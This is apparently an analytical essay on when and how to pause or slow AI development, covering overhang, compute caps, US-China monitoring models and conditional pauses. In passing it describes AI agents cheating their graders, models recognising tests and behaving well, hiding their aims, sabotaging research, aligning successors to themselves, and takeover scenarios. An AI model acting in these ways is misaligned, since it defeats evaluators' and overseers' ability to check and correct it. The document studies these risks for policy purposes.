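In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose made a similar argument. She wrote that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study and relied largely on theory. She called this period the last "pause" and thought the research it produced was pretty bad. She also considers alignment and capabilities almost inseparable, so stopping one might stall the other.

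Her comparison is a little unfair to a pause, because existing models remain available when development stops. If development had paused in 2023, researchers would still have had GPT-4, but they would have run out of new behaviour to study sooner than they would in a pause today.

The AI Futures Project adds that the risk per month is higher late in takeoff, so slowing down at that stage removes more risk. It sees a weakness in its own proposal to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities, because a fixed limit adds most of the extra time early, while AI is still relatively weak.

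### The case for pausing early

Some safety work has to start early. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of work done early and late. He thought specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because people can't see the distant future clearly. The research might address the wrong risk, or later tools might make it much easier. But training people, attracting others to the field and correcting its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits accumulate. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

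This is a good argument for starting some work early, but a weaker one for pausing early. A one-year pause that works delays the danger by a year whenever it happens, so a 25-year investigation or a treaty negotiation gains the same extra year from an early pause as from a late one. But a late pause lets researchers spend that year working with better models, so people would have little reason to prefer an early pause if they could be sure of getting the late one.

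The better argument for pausing early is that governments can't be sure of pausing in time. Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, points out that governments can't stop AI development the moment they decide to, and that by the time people are confident the models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, makes the same point about treaties, which could take many years. PauseAI also wants spare time in case a new method suddenly brings dangerous AI closer.

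One reader replied to Grace that the American government had just imposed controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, and could probably order the big American companies to stop very quickly. That seems right for a crude domestic halt but is less reassuring about a lasting one, because an agreement with China would take longer, and limiting who can use a model does not stop its developer from building the next one.

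A late pause might also be politically harder. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* warns against waiting until AI has transformed the economy, when a plan made for today's world may no longer work. But it also notes that people who lose their jobs to AI may demand a pause.

#### Whether one pause makes the next easier

Grace expects a pause now to make later ones much more likely. Many people don't support pausing because they think it is impossible, and a pause would prove them wrong. Officials would also learn how to run one before the stakes were highest. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early and people conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse another one when it would really help.

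There is little evidence on whether an early pause would help a later one. Some of Grace's readers compared a pause to the measures against COVID-19, which taught governments a lot but may have left the public less willing to accept such measures again. Another reader put the chance that an early pause would help a later one at about even, and thought a badly designed pause could discredit the idea, for instance by letting China catch up. *We're not ready* raises a related worry that campaigning for a full pause might produce only a partial one, with rules in some countries but not others.

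This uncertainty can matter more than anything researchers learn during the early pause. Suppose a year's pause late on would lower the risk ten times as much as a year's pause now. If pausing now raised the chance of the later pause by 20 percentage points, that increase would be worth twice as much as the early pause's direct benefit. If it lowered the chance by 20 points, the early pause would do more harm than good. The design of an early pause therefore matters. A short one with a clear purpose and a condition for ending it would be easier to defend afterwards than an open-ended one that seemed to achieve nothing.

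Belrose's objection applies whenever a pause might come. She thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely, and that the global institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal is a useful test because people now know what happened in the three years after it. Suppose every company had stopped training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months and had not made up the lost time afterwards.

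The research from those six months would probably have had modest value. Researchers could not yet study agents that attack other companies' systems or cheat the program grading them, because no such agents existed, and the experiments in which AI agents fixed alignment failures needed the models of 2026. The pause's supporters also did not agree on a plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate that autumn among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help.

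But the extra time would have been more useful than Amodei allows. The acceleration he dates to the summer of 2026 would have come around the start of 2027, giving researchers, evaluators and regulators six more months to prepare. They would not have had to spend those months studying GPT-4. Governments would also have learned whether they could stop AI development at all.

Suppose the risk is Amodei's 25%, and safety work lowered it at a rate of 0.05 a year in 2023 and lowers it at 0.5 a year now (both rates are invented). The left side of the rule for waiting was about 1.7% in 2023 and is about 17% today. The 2023 figure is below the 2.5% death rate that Bostrom uses, but above the actual rate of about 0.8% and far above an *h* of 0.1%. On these figures, a 2023 pause would have been a close call for people alive at the time and worthwhile for humanity's long-term future. A pause of the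 same length today would reduce the risk about nine times as much.

That supports the people who wanted to wait in 2023, but it does not mean that people should keep waiting. Next year's models will nearly always be better to study than this year's, so the argument for waiting could be repeated until it was too late. Suppose that postponing a pause by a year multiplies its value by *G*, and that there is a chance *d* that during the year dangerous AI arrives or a pause becomes impossible. Postponing is worth it only if

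*G* × (1 − *d*) > 1

In 2023, *d* was probably very small and models were about to become much more informative, so postponing was reasonable. The situation at the end of 2026 is different, because Lifland and colleagues think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If a pause would come too late after that milestone, *d* is above 50%, and a pause next year would have to be more than twice as valuable as one now to justify waiting. If *d* is 60%, it would have to be two and a half times as valuable. Someone who puts *d* at 10% can still reasonably wait, since next year's pause would have to be only about 11% more valuable.

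In the summer of 2026, some members of the AI Futures Project thought that slowing down aggressively at once would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them wanted a moderate slowdown to begin immediately, so that governments and companies would know how to slow down, and an aggressive one by the time the Automated Coder arrived, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They also warned that a government planning to wait for that milestone might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether AI had reached it when AI passed a more dangerous one.

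## How much time a pause would add

A month of pause need not add a month to the runway. Researchers may keep finding better methods while a training run waits, chips pile up, and rivals who did not stop get closer. Suppose dangerous AI is *R* months away. During a pause of *P* months, research continues at a share *f* of its usual pace, and afterwards it runs *g* times as fast as it would have without the pause. Then

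time added = *P* + (*R* − *f* × *P*) ÷ *g* − *R*

If *R* is 24 and *P* is 12, a pause that stops all the research adds 12 months. If a quarter of the research continues, the pause adds nine. If progress afterwards is also 20% faster, the pause adds five and a half, and if progress is 75% faster, it adds nothing.

### Research that continues during the wait

A pause adds less time if other research continues. In an extreme case, Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks while its other research went on. Lifland's median estimate is that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

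A rule that all computing power must go to customers would stop much more, but companies could try to get around it. The AI Futures Project says a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, then buy back the best results. It could also save customers' conversations and train on them later. The group would ban both practices and have auditors with access to the company's systems check that supposed customer work really is for customers.

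### Chips that pile up

Overhang is the stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a pause and speeds up progress when it ends. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model that shows how large the effect could be. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Computing power doubles every six months, whether or not anyone uses it for research, and the speed of research rises with its square root, so at any given level of capability that speed doubles every year. If a company pauses for *P* months at the start of takeoff, these assumptions imply that it reaches the end in month

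12 × log₂(2^(*P* ÷ 12) + 1.83)

| Pause at the start | Takeoff after the restart | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A year's pause at the start of takeoff adds only about five months, because the company gives up a year of slow research and later makes up much of it with more chips. The same pause 15 months into takeoff would add ten and a half months, since there would be little work left for the extra chips to speed up. This is another reason to pause late, if people can be sure of doing so.

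The table also shows that a three-year pause shortens takeoff from 18 months to less than four. People gain almost two years in total but lose most of the time they would have had with rapidly improving AI. Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from takeoffs that are too fast, and opposes a pause partly because it makes sudden jumps more likely.

Her argument depends on how people would have used the time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two years' worth of progress spread over two years with no progress for two years and then all of it at once. The two might be almost equally good for a treaty, a new regulator or long theoretical work, but the sudden jump is much worse for studying each new model before building the next.

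AI Impacts also doubts that progress would catch up completely. Impressive new systems attract researchers to the field, and a pause would mean fewer such systems. It might also reduce investment, since a company that can't train bigger models has less reason to buy chips. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate with or without a pause, but acknowledges that pacing could change this. A pause that lets companies sell as much AI as they like, though, gives them a good reason to keep buying chips. If governments stopped the growth in chips as well, a month's pause would add a full month in Gan's model.

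### Whether limits on chips also slow research

The usual reply to the overhang argument is that many methods can be found only through large experiments. If so, a limit on experiments as well as the final training run would slow the discovery of methods, leaving fewer to apply when the limit ended. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale.

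*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence so that halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. On METR's latest trend, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to 7.2 months, and going from a week's work to a year's would take about 40 months instead of 20. The paper tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, it found the same roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of time horizon. This supports the link between computing power and ability, but it is not direct evidence that researchers need more computing power to find better methods.

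Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of improving methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research chips^0.45

With the same labour, a company that lost 90% of its research chips would improve its methods at about 35% of its old speed. To regain that old speed, it would need between six and seven times as much labour. AI might supply the extra labour, but it needs chips to run. If AI did all the research and the chips it runs on were also cut by 90%, labour would fall by 90% too, and so would the speed of improvement.

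Tadepalli calculates that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once extra research chips are taken into account, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. If he is right, limits on research chips would add more time than METR's estimate suggests.

The opposing view is that once AI has automated AI research, the feedback loop could keep accelerating that research even on a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of computing power the best objection to this view. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models research that gets harder as methods improve. It probably underestimates how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow takeoff, because it assumes that a company never has to restart training from scratch.

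A limit on chips would therefore slow the search for methods, but probably not stop it. It would have less effect on researchers who can work without large experiments. Another commenter on Plan A worries that one of these researchers will publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware. Controlling the large data centres would then no longer be enough.

### How much particular measures would add

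The AI Futures Project has used its model to estimate the effect of several proposals. Most of these figures come from Lifland, and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate estimate |
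| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Spend at most 15% of computing power on capabilities | About a year, for the "intelligence explosion" in general | No separate estimate |

A two-week wait can add four weeks because it applies to every new model. Researchers always work with AI that is two weeks older than the best available, so each model arrives a little later and work on the next one starts later too. The six-week delay happens only once, and research continues during it.

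These estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the waiting periods are medians from wide distributions, and those for the 60 to 90-day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to an AI model. The delay would be shorter if companies could use minor updates immediately. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The model behind these estimates also did not predict the speed-up at Anthropic in its August forecast, so its errors about AI's effect on research can be large.

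The differences between the measures are more believable than the exact delays. Even if the model underestimated the pretraining delay by a factor of five, the true delay would be only about two weeks, much less than a 60-day wait would add if it stayed in place throughout takeoff.

The cap on capabilities research has the largest effect because it covers training, experiments and the AI systems that help with them. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities. If that share fell to 15% and its research chips fell in proportion, then by the formula above the company would improve its methods at roughly half the speed, even with the same number of researchers. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. They think the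 extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

### Four ways for one country to slow down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options that the American government could use without an agreement with China. They add time at different stages.

| Option | Rule | Where most of the extra time falls |
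|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to customers | At the level AI has reached when the pause begins |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Early in takeoff |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Late in takeoff |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it | Wherever the risk is highest, probably late |

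The minimum shares add most of their time early because the early part of takeoff already takes the longest. In Gan's model, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If a rule doubled the length of every stage, 15 of the 18 extra months would come in the first half, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

The rule about older models has the opposite effect. Early on, a nine-month-old model may be only somewhat worse than the newest one, but once AI is improving very quickly, a model that old will be far behind, so the rule will slow research much more. The rule matters most if takeoff would otherwise be fast, and has little effect if recursive self-improvement turns out to be weak. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would probably get to use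 new models before the companies used them for research. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

The group thinks a risk limit is the best option in principle, because it would slow companies down only when doing so made AI safer. It is also the hardest to run well, since it depends on estimates that nobody can check and that companies would try to influence. A temporary pause is the easiest to run well, and the group sees it mainly as a stopgap while governments prepare something better. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause does not give people the most time at the capability levels that matter most. That is a fair criticism of an early pause, but a pause at the right capability level would avoid it.

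In August, the AI Futures Project recommended either the minimum shares or the rule about older models. By November, elifland and romeo thought it would be best to combine a cap on research computing with a rule about older models, if politics allowed (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). The cap would slow research at once, while the rule would have more effect in the long run.

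### How much time the American lead allows

If only American companies stopped, the useful length of their pause would depend on how quickly Chinese companies could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead in capabilities, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up during such a pause. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in America, and a pause would leave them less and less to copy.

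Gan turns this into a formula. Let *G* be the gap in capability when the leader stops, *a* the follower's own research speed, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. If these speeds stay constant, the follower catches up after

(1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δ* × *G* ÷ *a*) months

Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and keeping pace, and four-fifths of its progress comes from copying. After the leader stops, the follower gradually slows towards a fifth of its original speed, so it needs about 12 months to catch up. If all its progress came from its own research, it would need only six.

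The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's main example. He took it and the lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated what share of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying for the two to be consistent. Nobody has measured the real share. Gan got 81% in a version of the model where research speeds up over time. With the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up time would imply 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

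Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the American lead in research is only a few months, but thinks the country's roughly nine-to-one lead in computing power matters more. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and he estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. American companies could therefore slow down, let China come closer, and still match its pace with a fraction of their chips. This approach would fail if export controls stopped working, and it would work less well if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies competed with each other.

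The nine-to-one ratio also raises doubts about the 12-month catch-up time. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. A follower that had a ninth of the leader's computing power and used its chips equally well would do much more research. The cases Gan calculates suggest it would catch up in about eight or nine months. With equal computing power and no copying, it would need only 4.4 months. Chinese companies may use their chips less productively, but 12 months still looks somewhat optimistic.

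Better security could add time. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth in the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Parrack and the AI Futures Project worry that China could eliminate much of the lead by stealing a finished model. If a pause gave companies time to prevent this, they might end up with a larger lead than if they had raced. Parrack adds that accidents also cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be much slower.

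### Why a shared pause gets harder to keep

If the United States and China both stopped, neither would lose ground as long as both kept the agreement. But chips would continue to pile up, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarted could catch up. In Gan's main example, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

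He then asks whether monitoring could keep both countries in the agreement. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, racing is worth 1, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't respond. If one country finds that the other is cheating before it has caught up, it restarts its own research, and both are racing again. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must therefore be at least 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1 are together worth about 2.5, the same as cooperating.

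If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month, and catching up takes *w* months, a 32% chance of detection requires

*m* × *w* ≥ 0.383

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 0.056, and *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The time needed to catch up falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9.

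| Month of the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.00)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
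|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

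With cheaper monitoring, the calculation ends in month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would finish before a cheater could catch up. Equal safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. This makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries reason to pay for more monitoring.

Month 18.9 depends on numbers Gan chose for the values of cooperating, racing and cheating, the cost of monitoring, and the growth in computing power. He does not offer it as a forecast, and he writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He also assumed that the leader would need a fixed 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If growing computing power shortened that time too, cooperation might last only until month 12.4.

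In the game, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a serious defeat in itself. Yet a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would still not finish takeoff first in this model, even if the leader waited until the scheduled restart. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. Many governments would still find a 32% chance of detecting a cheater too low, whatever the follower's incentives.

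The time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate, and this conclusion depends least on these choices. A treaty would therefore need to tighten monitoring each year, end earlier or limit chips.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A would need an agreement to last much longer than the one in Gan's main example. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The five-year pause alone is about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's example.

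The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins much earlier in AI development, at the Automated Coder. Plan A would also inspect data centres far more thoroughly, which might make monitoring more effective. But it would bring China closer to the United States in both chips and methods, and near-equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating. If the two countries were exactly equal and 12 months of secret progress were decisive, cooperation in his example would last only until month 12.4.

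Plan A's deal holds back improvements in methods from about 2030 while companies continue to add chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that ten times as much computing power makes takeoff about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would be 25 times faster and take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same takeoff would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day. If takeoff speed instead grew with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the takeoff would take about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040, which is still very little time to respond.

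Unused methods would also accumulate, because the countries in the deal would ban companies from using the most dangerous published discoveries. Anyone who cheated could use them all at once.

This is why the AI Futures Project makes "mutually assured compute destruction" part of the plan. Each country keeps nearly all its data centres where the other can destroy them, and its chips stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy that country's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. They might have only days to detect the cheating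 and decide whether to respond.

Forethought suggests instead stopping the growth in chips and letting methods improve slowly. This would leave much less unused computing power for a cheater or a renewed race. One commenter on Plan A thinks a similar approach could add 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The main drawback is that better methods may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read, whereas larger versions of today's models might remain easier to monitor. Methods are also easier than chips to steal and use in a secret project.

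Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting chips first. If that was a mistake, countries could build more data centres later. If they built the data centres first and then found that they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy equipment that much of their economies depended on.

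## Choosing a policy when both times are unknown

Nobody knows how much time is left or how much time safety work needs, and comparing the best guess for each can be badly misleading. In an invented example, dangerous AI is one year (40% probability), three years (40%) or ten years (20%) away. Safety work needs two years (30%), eight years (40%) or thirty years (30%), however much time is left.

Safety work has a 26% chance of finishing in time, even though it needs 12.8 years on average and the average time left is 3.6 years. Adding two years raises that chance to 38%, and adding six raises it to 54%, if the added time counts in full. Comparing only the averages would make a two-year pause look useless, because they are about nine years apart.

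| Years added | Chance of finishing in time | Case that the extra time rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | None |
| 1 | 38% | One year left, two needed |
| 5 | 54% | Three years left, eight needed |
| 7 | 70% | One year left, eight needed |
| 20 | 76% | Ten years left, thirty needed |
| 27 | 88% | Three years left, thirty needed |
| 29 | 100% | One year left, thirty needed |

The two-year pause helps only if safety work would have been one year late, while the six-year pause also helps if it would have been five years late. The benefit jumps because each time can take only three values, and a realistic forecast would give a smoother curve. Even then, the value of adding a year to a pause would depend on how likely safety work is to be late by about the length of the pause, which can't be read from the averages. If rivals or an overhang made only half of a pause count, the six-year pause would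 add three years and do no better than the two-year one.

The two times may also be related. AI that is good at research could shorten both, so safety work would usually be quick when little time is left. If the short times coincide as often as these probabilities allow, safety work never finishes in time without a pause, but has a 30% chance of doing so with a two-year pause. Safety work could instead be slow when little time is left, perhaps because a sudden takeoff leaves researchers with systems they don't understand. If that happens as often as the probabilities allow, the chance of finishing in time is 30% with or without a two-year pause. A six-year pause raises the chance to 60% in both cases.

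### Stopping too early and stopping too late

The case for stopping early relies partly on the fact that people can end an unnecessary pause but can't undo a catastrophe. As an invented example, if an unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to pause when necessary does 50, pausing is the better bet once the chance that it is necessary exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

This works for a single decision but less well as a standing rule. A government that paused every time the chance reached 2% should expect about 49 unnecessary pauses for each necessary one. If each unnecessary pause made companies and other governments 5% less likely to comply with the next, the chance of compliance would halve after 14 pauses. Supporters would also struggle to defend any particular pause, because outsiders would see no catastrophe whether it was successful or unnecessary.

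Stopping too early isn't fully reversible either, because people whom advanced AI might have saved die during the delay. This is why Bostrom's optimal delay for people alive today is finite.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that there was a 10 to 50% chance of laws with no fixed end date that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He pointed out that some past moratoriums ended soon and others lasted. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning are still in force. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

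Barnett gave two reasons why an AI pause might also be prolonged. If companies had to prove that a system was safe, and the main worry was that it might be hiding its intentions, they might not manage it for decades. The overhang would also grow with every year of the pause, so governments would expect a bigger jump in capabilities on restarting and have more reason to extend the pause again.

His 10 to 50% is the chance that such laws come about at all, not the chance that a short pause fails to end on time. But even a small chance of overrunning matters. If a six-month pause had a 10% chance of lasting ten years, its expected length would be almost a year and a half.

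Barnett also worried about enforcement. He thought human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations to train, an amount of computing that cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made computer hardware many times more expensive, a decade of progress might bring the price back down. He concluded that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. This is in tension with his worry that a ban could become permanent by accident, since a ban so hard to enforce is less likely to last.

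He accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he saw little evidence of one in 2023, when the arguments for catastrophe were mostly abstract. The incidents of 2026 weaken that reply. His point about drift still holds, and it is a good reason to give any pause an expiry date, so that it ends unless legislators vote to renew it. This would not stop a government that wanted a permanent ban.

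### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

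The experts trace the dilemma to several causes. Developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Models have also become better at detecting when someone is testing them. Companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

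For these reasons, waiting doesn't reliably produce evidence. A government could learn little in two years if companies published nothing and the tests stayed poor, but much more in six months if it paid for better tests and required companies to report incidents. Governments can affect how fast the evidence arrives, so the choice is less stark than the word "dilemma" suggests.

The experts make no policy recommendations. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two kinds of rule that might ease the dilemma. One requires safety measures when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires developers to show evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference matters most when there is no good evidence of danger or safety, because development then continues under the first rule but stops under the second.

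None of the main policies requires anyone to know when dangerous AI will arrive, but each requires some other knowledge:

| Policy | What people need to know | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | That the near-term risk is more than negligible | A long pause for no benefit |
| Pause when set evidence appears | Which evidence means danger, and that it will appear in time | Development continues past the danger |
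| A speed limit that changes with the evidence | How much good or harm the next step could do | A limit set by guesswork |
| A cap on monthly risk | The risk itself | Disputes over numbers that nobody can check |
| Resilience | Which kinds of damage people could recover from | Some wasted preparation, and gaps elsewhere |

### Pausing when set evidence appears

Under a conditional pause, companies continue development until a model shows a specified dangerous ability, then stop until they can show that the risk is under control. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the voluntary version, which AI companies call if-then commitments. Test results trigger the stop, so nobody has to forecast when a model will reach that point, and everyone knows in advance who has to do what.

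A conditional pause is easier to agree on than an immediate one. Companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing, and someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away can accept a threshold they never expect a model to reach. Researchers also get better models to study in the meantime. The main drawbacks are that a conditional rule is harder to explain, easier to game and more likely to miss the danger.

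How often the rule would miss a dangerous model depends on the tests. In an invented example, a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the tests catch 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models can recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only 30% of them, a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to 16%, and the company learns little even if it follows the rule exactly.

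A threshold also has to leave time to react. If reacting takes nine months, then at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months the threshold has to be set at about 18% of the time horizon that would be dangerous. Regulators could set it even lower to be safe, but a low enough threshold amounts to an immediate pause.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies publish very different thresholds and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Disagreement about a threshold can block action, as it has in climate negotiations, and without enforcement companies tend to give in to the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company also has to train a model before testing it. If the model could do serious damage while in use only inside the company, the danger might begin before the test.

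### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A conditional pause has two settings, go and stop, whereas in *Technology Speed Limits* the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a rule with many settings. People learn about a technology by expanding its use, which may do irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays its benefits. A regulator has to balance the two while dealing with a company that knows more than the regulator and takes more risk than society would like.

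Their solution works like this:

1. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology by now if it were in charge itself, given everything it knows.
2. That level becomes the limit. The company can stay below it but can't go past it.
3. As time passes and use of the technology grows, the regulator learns more and decides how far to raise the limit.

The limit never falls in their model, because no one can undo an expansion. If the news is bad, the regulator stops raising the limit.

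A small example shows why a one-sided limit is enough. The next step in AI development brings a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous, but the company bears only half of the loss. Society should take the step if the chance of danger is below one third, while the company wants to take it if the chance is below one half. Between one third and one half, the company would go ahead against society's interest, and the limit stops it. If the company holds back because it privately knows that the chance is above one half, society wants it to hold back too, so the regulator never needs to push the company to go faster.

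Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns and however much more risk it wants to take. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can beat the regulator's own choice. They also prove that, if the technology can reach only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters for AI because a company that expects a regulator to back down has little reason to comply.

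The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company. The regulator still needs a starting estimate of how dangerous AI is, along with the size of the possible gains and losses. The model also has only one company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. People who want to pause AI and people who want to pace it disagree on these questions.

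They think the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger models have since done no significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. That supports learning by doing while the risk of each step is small. It is weaker evidence about later steps, because a method that did little harm with GPT-4 could do great harm with a model that can hide its aims.

The limit can also account for safety research, which might make a dangerous technology safe during the wait. But the right limit then depends on how fast the research works, which nobody has measured.

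### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project would regulate risk directly instead of relying on these indirect measures. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a maximum. The group gives 1% a month as an example.

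That figure comes from an illustration in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of takeover and the cap reduces that chance to about 40%. Spread over three companies, a 40% risk is about 0.9% a month for each if takeoff lasts 18 months and 0.6% if it lasts 30. The group calls the limit "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the harm would be far greater.

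The cap's advantage is that it rewards anything that makes AI safer. A company could continue development if it used a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or if it gave someone the authority to switch off a misbehaving model. Neither step would help it under a limit on computing power. If a company caught its model trying to align its successor to itself, the cap would push the company to take that model out of use, while other rules would only slow the company down.

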